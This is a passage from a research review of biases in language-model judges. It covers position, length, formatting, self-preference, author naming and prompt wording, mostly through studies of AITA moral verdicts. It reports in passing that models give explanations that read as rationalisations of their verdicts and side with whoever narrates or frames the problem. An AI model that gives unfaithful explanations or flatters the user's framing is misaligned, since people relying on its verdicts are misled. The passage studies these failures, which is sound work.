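The paper treats the loss of neutrality as a failure and concludes that current training may create only "a facade of neutrality", which disappears once a model has to judge. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) provides some support for this from a model's internal activity. An instruction-trained model gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, but a probe, a classifier that reads this activity, still placed almost all of them slightly on the Republican side. The same paper warns, however, that when a model must choose, its choices may line up with one party's positions by coincidence, so partisan-looking verdicts are not enough to establish a political bias.

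A judge may also have good reason to name a winner. In GPT-4o's vegetarianism example, the case in favour cites the American Dietetic Association and gives a United Nations figure for livestock emissions, while the case against cites no sources. GPT-4o mentioned these sources when explaining its verdict, and a meat-eater could reasonably agree that the case in favour was better supported. The verdict would be belief-conditioned scoring only if GPT-4o had rated that case higher because it agreed with the conclusion, and one pair of unequal texts can't establish that it did.

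Some of the written cases are more lopsided than that. In one AITA post, a user asks whether it was wrong to call a man vain for filming himself handing out sandwiches to homeless people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, assigned to defend the user, wrote that the user was right to examine the man's motives but unfair to assume the worst of him without evidence. The case for the other side also criticised the user, so a tie between the two would be little evidence of whether the judge was neutral on the quarrel.

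What counts as neutral depends on the request. The experts who drew up the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) concluded that a question about what people should do calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the reader. If a user asks for the case for one side, writing that case is neutral, while refusing isn't. By the same logic, a model could decline to say whether people should be vegetarian and still fairly judge which of two essays on the subject is better. The No-Consensus Benchmark compares neutrality across requests that call for different kinds of response.

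People seem to want balance when they ask a model for an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers to political questions, compared with 14% of one-sided ones. But they were rating answers rather than debate verdicts, and people who ask for a verdict may be less satisfied with a tie.

People also disagree about when to call a draw. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared human preferences between research ideas with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners in 10% of cases. Most of their disagreements were over whether there was a winner. Similar disagreements arise over whether a model's answer is neutral. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a human and a Claude Opus model labelled 116 moral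 answers, chosen to include many borderline ones. They disagreed about whether some answers took a side, but when both thought an answer did, they always agreed on which side it took.

Radharapu and colleagues concede that a lack of consensus doesn't by itself make neutrality the right response. Their example is alcohol, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so developers may want a model to take a definite position in each country. They still think neutrality is reasonable for the ten datasets in their benchmark. Their view is easier to accept for the question of whether live music beats recorded music than for the question of whether Adam and Eve existed.

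There is still a case for allowing ties. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating can be correct. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a verdict in such cases leaves a value judgement to the model, then makes the result look as if it followed from the rubric. The danger is greatest when developers use the verdicts as training rewards. If GPT-4o's three votes for the vegetarian essay were used this way, they would push the trained model towards vegetarianism, even if GPT-4o had judged only the quality of the writing.

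## Changing the order, length or named author of an argument

GPT-4o's three votes for the vegetarian essay could reflect the essay's quality, GPT-4o's own view of eating meat, or something superficial such as the essay's length. To test for superficial influences, researchers keep the arguments the same, change one surface feature and count how many verdicts change. In a debate on the car ban, they might put the opposing speech first, pad one speech with filler, or attribute one to a taxi driver.

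### What a changed verdict means

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only cases that the judge decided correctly before the edit, to separate bias from ordinary errors such as overlooking a factual mistake. This is impossible for value-laden debates, so an experiment on them can show that a feature changed the verdict, but not that the change made it wrong.

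Some verdicts also change when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made the same comparisons ten times, and between 2.9% and 7.6% of verdicts changed from run to run. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract this noise from the share of verdicts that change after an edit. If 12% change after the edit and 4% change when the judge is given the original prompt again, they attribute 8 percentage points to the edit. They call the effect a bias only if the 95% confidence interval for that difference lies entirely above 5 points.

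### Order

On general judging tasks, recent models show little overall preference for either position. In mid-2025, Soumik gave five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B) pairs of identical answers, so any preference had to come from position. Position bias never exceeded 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Order still changed many individual verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested models on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the stronger MiniMax models, M2 to M2.7.

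These results are compatible because flips in opposite directions cancel out in Soumik's score, and a judge that reads two identical texts can easily call a tie. Soumik's other data show similar instability. Each judge made 400 ordinary chat comparisons in both orders, and a program recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This added between 33 and 69 ties per judge, so at least 8% to 17% of each judge's verdicts depended on the order or on chance.

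The newest language models seem less affected by the order of the answers. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost about 37 times less to run than the 2026 language models. All eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped.

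A verdict that flips when the order of the arguments changes shows that the judge had no stable view of the case. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers. Verdicts that flipped were right 47% to 51% of the time. A figure near half is expected, because when two verdicts on the same pair contradict each other, exactly one of them is right. Verdicts that held were right 60% to 69% of the time, so about a third of them were wrong.

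All of these figures come from general tasks, in which one answer is often clearly better. Debates about values are more likely to be close, and in a close debate a small bias can change the verdict. Suppose speaking first adds five points to a judge's confidence in a side, and speaking second subtracts five. A side at 70% would win in either order, but a side at 52% would win with 57% if it went first and lose with 47% if it went second. Lukassen and colleagues saw this pattern in the probabilities of the typed decision models, where most edits mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of.

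Evidence from complete debates is harder to interpret. In 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 leaned towards the last speaker. It also favoured some labels for the two sides over others, even when the researchers shuffled the positions, though not when they called the sides P and C. Favouring a label is plainly a bias, but favouring the last speaker may not be, because that speaker can answer everything said before and nobody can reply. Researchers can't simply swap the speeches to check, since a rebuttal makes no sense before the speech it rebuts. The same problem makes the second-speaker advantage in sequential moral debates harder to interpret.

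Speaking order also affects human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates based on four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, two models accused different suspects, and the participants, who had not read the story, chose between them. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker won 61% of the verdicts overall, and 71% in debates where the researchers had added no rhetorical tricks.

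This gap could come from differences between the stories rather than a strong preference for the first speaker, because the researchers never reversed the speakers within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. In one story where that accuser spoke second, about a briefcase stolen on a train, only 29% of participants were right. The innocent porter, whose accuser spoke first, may have looked guiltier than the culprit.

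Six models judged the same debates: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. On the four debates without added tricks, they chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, or 38%. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to show that models prefer the second speaker, but they give no sign that models share the human participants' apparent preference for the first. The verdicts on the other 64 debates can't show how easily rhetoric sways models, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept a doctored debate only if at least one model moved towards the doctored side and none moved away.

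### Length and style

Verbosity bias can favor either longer or shorter answers. Soumik took 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and had a model expand them to an average of 178 words without adding any facts. Each judge then compared the short and long versions. In a separate test, each judge compared a plain-prose answer with the same content in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version.

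| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five still favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

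Padding can make an answer look either thorough or long-winded, so Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test, to detect judges that reward length, and the better answer in another, to detect judges that penalise it. Whether such a penalty is a bias is debatable. Both answers in each pair were correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge that switches to the other answer when the better one is padded may have a good reason.

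Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3-70B. To check whether markdown simply makes text easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. However, there were only two annotators, and they agreed with each other just 53% of the time. The judges' preference for markdown was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and code, and much weaker for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A debate speech is probably closer to creative writing than to mathematics, so the overall figures may overstate how much markdown helps a speech.

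Tone can also affect a judge's decision. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A judge might reasonably mark down an emotional answer to a mathematics problem because the emotion is out of place. But anger or fear may be part of the argument in a speech about war or abortion, so a judge that marks down emotion there too could penalise a side for taking the question seriously.

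In the detective debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether people favour longer arguments. Lengthening one side's case moved verdicts towards it by about 11 points (confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). Even if that shift is real, it doesn't prove that people reward length itself, because the longer case also contained a second reason and more supporting facts. Tests of model judges that use longer speeches have the same problem.

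### Text that the judge wrote

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may deserve their high scores. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own writing and favour it. Much of the later work has tried to separate this preference from real differences in quality.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the score a judge gives its own answers minus the score they get from "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality. If a judge gives its own essay 8 and the gold score is also 8, the high mark is not evidence of bias.

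A judge that got a hard question wrong may prefer its own answer because it also fails to recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours a similarly inferior answer by another model. If the rates were 40% and 35%, for example, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference.

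A judge may also favour text from models of its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures this preference on panels where no judge scores its own text. It also records the probability each judge assigns to the wording of each answer, since a model might favour text simply because it resembles what it would write.

These methods work best when the quality of an answer can be checked. On a value-laden question, the gold score would come from people or models with values of their own. A model might also favour a speech by a model from the same family because both learned the same political views. Studies need to rule this out, because it would be belief-conditioned scoring rather than a preference for familiar prose.

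*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides some evidence on contested topics. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements per topic on 24 topics, including lockdowns, Taiwan's sovereignty and the war in Gaza, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated how far they agreed with ten versions of every statement. One version named no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to different sources: a person; a person from France, China or the United States; an unspecified language model; and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 assessments.

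When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with the other models'. Some larger gaps were probably not due to self-preference. On the structure of healthcare systems, o3-mini gave its own statements 95% and Grok 2's 88.5%, and DeepSeek Reasoner also preferred its own to Grok 2's. But Grok 2 also gave its own statements a lower score (89.8%) than the other models' (94.2% to 94.8%), so the cause was more likely something in Grok 2's statements.

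### The author's name

Naming an author had much larger effects on some topics than on others. All four models agreed less with statements when Germani and Spitale attributed them to a person from China than when no author was named. Across all topics, agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6.

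DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwanese independence 85% when the named author was "a person" and 0% when it was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The same model's rating of a pro-Ukrainian statement fell from 95% to 15%. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when the named author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement did not fit the American system.

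Germani and Spitale argue that this happens because the models assume people share their government's position and judge the statement from that position, not because of hostility towards Chinese people. The exceptions support this explanation. There was no visible effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed about one point more with statements attributed to a Chinese author. Whatever the cause, a judge isn't assessing the argument if it gives a score of zero because it expects the author to hold a different view.

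The averages need careful interpretation because agreement with unattributed statements was already close to 100%, so naming an author could lower a rating far more than raise it. The models also rated statements one at a time instead of choosing between opponents. If both sides of a debate came from the same country, a general drop in ratings for authors from that country might not change the winner, but the zeros for authors who depart from their government's line could.

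Other labels had smaller effects on average. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than one point for Mistral, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2. Every model except o3-mini agreed less, on average, with statements it was told it had written. There were exceptions on particular topics. On the origin of COVID-19, for example, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% with statements it was told were its own and about 95% with those it was told another model had written. So a judge that favours its own writing when the author is unnamed will not necessarily favour text attributed to it.

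These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Lukassen and colleagues found a related effect in October 2026. Several typed decision models sided with an answer attributed to a famous model, even though the prompt had told them to ignore the names.

### Remedies and their side effects

Judging each pair in both orders and counting mismatched verdicts as ties raised the agreement between Soumik's judges and people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary chat comparisons. On LLMBar, the same method lowered the accuracy of all five judges. The table shows this drop, along with the results of three other remedies.

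| Judge | No remedy | Both orders | Reasoning first | Scoring rubric | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 81.0% |

Much of the contrast comes from how ties are treated. People called a tie in 24% of the chat comparisons, while most of the judges did so in only 3% or 4%, so extra ties often matched the human verdict. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. It is not known which case a value-laden debate resembles, so it is safer to report contradictory verdicts separately from the ties that a judge declares.

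Asking the judge twice also doubles the computation. *Will the Judge Flip?* reports that simple classifiers predicted which verdicts would flip from the judge's internal activity during one evaluation, and did so better than signals from outside the model. A researcher could then repeat only the doubtful cases, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Forcing the judge to reason before its verdict worked better on LLMBar, where it helped four of the five judges and left Gemini 2.5 Pro unchanged. It also weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. But it gave GPT-4o a preference for longer answers, moving its score from −0.04 to +0.26. On the chat comparisons, it cut the number of ties Claude Sonnet 4 called in 400 cases from 98, almost exactly as many as people had called, to 14. The model's agreement with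 people still rose from 58.0% to 65.2%, but calling so few ties may be a problem when judging divisive questions.

A program can easily and reliably remove the author's name before the judge sees the text. This prevents the drops that Germani and Spitale found, but it doesn't prevent self-preference, because a model can still favour its own style. Speakers can also reveal their identity within the argument, for example by mentioning that they are a soldier or a nurse. Deleting that sentence would remove the cue, but it could also remove evidence if the argument rests on what the speaker has seen.

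Panels of judges are meant to cancel out individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. If they tend to go wrong on the same cases, the second and third votes add little.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated. Their measure, ρ, is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when the judges always succeed or fail together. When they sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Under their formula for correlated votes, three judges that are each right 70% of the time and have a ρ of 0.7 reach a combined accuracy of only about 70.4%. The observed gains were also small. One vote by Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. Panels of different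 models also did worse than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

A panel of judges can't cancel a preference that its members share. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3-70B might offset each other on length, since they have opposite preferences. But most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown, so a vote among them would favor it too.

Having two judges debate the verdict produced larger changes. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-1.7B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final decisions were 31.7 points more accurate than those of the first round. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not log how often this happened. The weaker judge may also have just adopted the stronger one's verdicts. After a debate between Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were right 89.7%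 of the time, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone.

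## Rewording the case or the instructions

Tests that reword the case or the question put to the judge are harder to design than tests that swap two speeches or delete a name, because rewording can easily change the meaning.

The fullest evidence on value-laden cases comes from personal quarrels. For *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 AITA posts from January to March 2025, in which narrators describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model edited every post in eleven ways, and four other models judged the results: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed. The four models gave 129,156 judgments in all.

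### Verdicts that change without an edit

Suppose a judge blames the narrator in 90% of runs of the same prompt and clears them in the other 10%. The chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so an edit that had no effect would still seem to flip 18% of such verdicts. This rate is the noise floor, which Lukassen and colleagues subtract from the flip rate after an edit.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran unedited posts repeatedly and found noise floors from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. But a model's noise floor on one task can't be applied to another. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the run, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100.

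Yorke set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. A low temperature makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Verdicts vary most between runs in close cases. When GPT-4.1 had scored a pair as an exact tie, the outcome changed on 43.4% of Yorke's reruns, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose closely matched answers to 29 questions, only two of them about ethics, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict. Comparing two runs would give a higher figure, since on a question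 where 14% of runs depart from the majority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time. A majority vote took 11 runs on average to reach a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict.

Subtracting the noise floor is more complicated if an edit also changes how noisy the judge is. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of blaming the narrator from 90% to 70%. Single runs of the two versions will give different verdicts in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. Subtracting the original version's floor of 18% leaves 16 points. The edited version's floor is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, so subtracting the average of the two floors leaves only 4 points. Yorke uses the average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare their edits with the floor for unedited posts alone, so their smaller differences should be read cautiously.

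### Edits to the story

The table shows how often verdicts changed in the AITA study.

| Model | Same prompt again | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Changed point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

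The surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, for example about the weather. A good judge should ignore these edits, and the average flip rate of 7.5% was no higher than the noise floor. But GPT-4.1's rate was nearly twice its floor, and DeepSeek V3's was well below its floor. Such edits are unlikely to make a judge more consistent, so the floors are only rough guides.

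Some surface edits also removed relevant details. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two people checked 100 edited posts and both found the core conflict intact in every one, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

Irrelevant text can have a larger effect on small models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before 250 AITA posts in the prompt. Unpleasant passages made Gemma-3-4B 7.1 percentage points more likely to blame everyone involved. The difference was 4.45 points when compared with neutral passages, so part of the effect came from adding any passage at all. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect on the same posts.

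The six persuasion cues in the AITA study were added sentences, three against the narrator and three in the narrator's favour. In the first three, the narrator expressed guilt, said that friends disapproved, or admitted that this kind of thing had happened before. In the other three, the narrator declared innocence, said that friends approved, or complained that the other person always behaved this way.

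The overall flip rate of 10.8% is close to the noise floor, and DeepSeek V3's rate is below it. The direction of the flips is better evidence of an effect, because noise pushes verdicts both ways about equally. Cues against the narrator turned 1,931 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 601 the other way. Even cues in the narrator's favour turned more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938).

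In one post, a man says his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure and nudged her to reconsider, which upset her and made her feel judged. The post ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him.

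Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he had failed to respect her autonomy. But he had done the same thing in the original post, where three models had found no fault. So the explanations don't show what changed the verdict, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest reading such explanations as rationalisations. They propose that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes another backfire, in which GPT-5.2 chose to save the young more often when a user preferred to save the old.

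A judge could reasonably consider some of these cues. An admission that the narrator has acted this way before is a new fact about their conduct. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence, since the narrator chooses whom to ask and what to report, but friends may know things that the post leaves out. A declaration of innocence adds no facts about the tea. It might still matter to someone judging the man's character, because he no longer seems to doubt himself, but it should not change the verdict if the question is only whether he was wrong to query her choice.

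### The change of narrator

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise can explain, but the switch from first to third person may account for only a small part of this. One version retold the post in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other removed the references to Reddit, turning "AITA" into "Am I at fault?", and flipped 21.3% even though it kept the first person.

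Both versions rewrote the whole post and changed the labels the judge could choose from, replacing "You're the Asshole" with a label such as "At_Fault". These labels don't mean quite the same thing, because someone who forgets to pass on a message may be at fault without being an asshole. The judge may therefore have been right to change some of its verdicts when the labels changed.

Who narrates the case can also matter. A first-person narrator has an interest in the outcome, so a careful judge would allow for what the account leaves out, but models often seem not to. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a test that tells the same conflict from each side, and its base model sided with whoever was narrating in 45.3% of cases. If a neutral retelling removes the narrator's advantage, a changed verdict could be an improvement.

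In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models on 847 AITA posts and found that translating the posts into another language also changed verdicts. A judge should ignore the language a case is written in, but translation may also change how rude a remark sounds.

### Which verdicts flip

Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two different flip rates for them, 30.2% overall and 54.0% in a breakdown by original verdict. The same breakdown gives 50.6% for verdicts that blamed both parties, 29.8% for those that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party.

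The rates in the breakdown can't be averages over all eleven edits. The other party took the blame in 55.6% of the original verdicts. If the other verdicts flipped at 29.8% or more, the overall rate would be at least 0.556 × 8.9% + 0.444 × 29.8%, or about 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The 30.2% figure is compatible with that overall rate and is probably the average over all the edits. The paper doesn't explain what the 54.0% covers, so it is safer to use the breakdown only for its ranking, in which verdicts of shared or absent blame are the least stable and verdicts blaming the other party are the most stable.

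Repeating the unedited prompt also helps predict which verdicts an edit will flip. When a language model's repeated verdicts were nearly unanimous, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model predicted flips in 15% to 25% of cases. When the verdicts were more mixed, it predicted flips in 35% to 55%.

### Edits to the instructions

The standard prompt in the AITA study asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three alternatives. One asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate field for developers' standing instructions. The third gave the model only the post, and another model classified the reply. The table shows how often each alternative changed the verdict on the 100 unedited posts in the sample.

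| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No request for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The paper reports 67.6% agreement (kappa 0.55) between the structured formats, those that request a verdict. GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor, meaning its verdicts changed least when the same prompt was repeated. Yet moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, ten times that floor.

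Moving the instructions to the system prompt is the clearest case of a change that a judge should ignore. The system-prompt version also shortened the definitions of the labels, but neither change affects who was in the wrong. Even so, the judges blamed one party alone more often with the instructions in the system prompt (78.8% of verdicts) than under the standard prompt (71.0%).

Asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict adds no evidence, but it may change how well the model considers the case. It raised the share of verdicts that blamed both parties or neither from 15.2% to 20.5%. If the extra reasoning helps, some of the changed verdicts are corrections, but nobody can tell how many without known correct answers.

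Yorke found that GPT-4.1's verdicts were less consistent when it explained its reasoning first. Setups that required reasoning before the verdict changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when rerun, while those that required only the label changed 2.0% to 7.0%. The label-only judge also called more ties, on 43.5% of prompts compared with 18.5%. Its prompt left out several other instructions, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause of either difference.

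Not asking for a verdict made the largest difference, cutting the share of replies that blamed only the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%. On the unedited posts, 21.0% of replies contained no verdict, and many offered sympathy and practical advice. This doesn't mean that the models would judge the narrator less harshly if asked, since a reply can offer comfort without giving a verdict.

The classifier may also have exaggerated the 55.0% flip rate. On 59 test replies, its category matched one human rater's 47.5% of the time and the other's 55.9%, while the raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. It labeled replies as having no verdict far more often than the raters did. It was much better at the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, with a kappa of 0.79 or more, so the fall in blame is better supported than the flip rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes a wider dispute about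 whether much of the prompt sensitivity in published tests comes from how programs read the answers.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gives a reason to think that free text isn't itself the problem. Models chose between two courses of action and stated their decisions in their own words, and another model classified the answers. The classified decisions correlated strongly with the original models' numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87).

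Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not much more consistent. The four in the AITA study (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) flipped 19.4% of verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured formats in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. The share was 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for R1, the reasoning version of the same model. It was 58.9% for GPT-4.1 and 78.4% for o3-mini, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning.

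### Newer models

Some tests on 2026 models found much less instability. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios. In each configuration, the verdict varied across three identical runs on at most 7 scenarios. The models gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 pairs of paraphrases, and turning on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of verdicts.

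Ten pairs are a weak test, since a model that changes its answer on a quarter of all paraphrases would still give consistent answers on at least 9 of 10 pairs about 24% of the time. Many of Madur's scenarios also seem to have been easy for the models, as all five agreed on 79 of the 100. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found that answers were stable under paraphrase, using 262 pairs of prompts.

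Paraphrases usually keep the question the same, but newer models can still contradict themselves when the question changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* asked ten models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and "yes" to the second 30% of the time. The first result implies that it supports the action 20% of the time, and the second implies 70%, since it answered "no" to opposing the action that often. The difference, 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, measures its bias towards "no" on a scale from −1 to 1.

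Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, scored −0.91, so it said no to almost everything. About −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the printed options. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, but when the researchers replaced yes and no with neutral labels and balanced the order of the options, it had a preference of +0.42 for affirming whatever the question proposed. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind. For a debate on the car ban, it would be safer to ask which speaker won than whether the speaker for the ban won.

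### Averaging over wordings

Researchers can average verdicts over several prompts so that no single wording decides the result. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses three forms of each question, two orders of the options and ten repeats, for 60 answers per scenario. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and the spread of the answers shows how much the verdict depends on the wording. Averaging can't remove a bias that every version shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models marking essays were consistent with themselves but that each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, so repeating the marking made the scores more precise without correcting the bias.

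Perfect stability would be an odd standard, because people's moral judgements shift with order and wording too, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out. Training can also make a judge more consistent without making it fairer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, after a model was trained on moral arguments, 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas flipped when the options were swapped, down from 14.3% before training. But it still sided with the person telling the story in 44.0% of cases, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often than before.

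## Telling the judge what someone thinks

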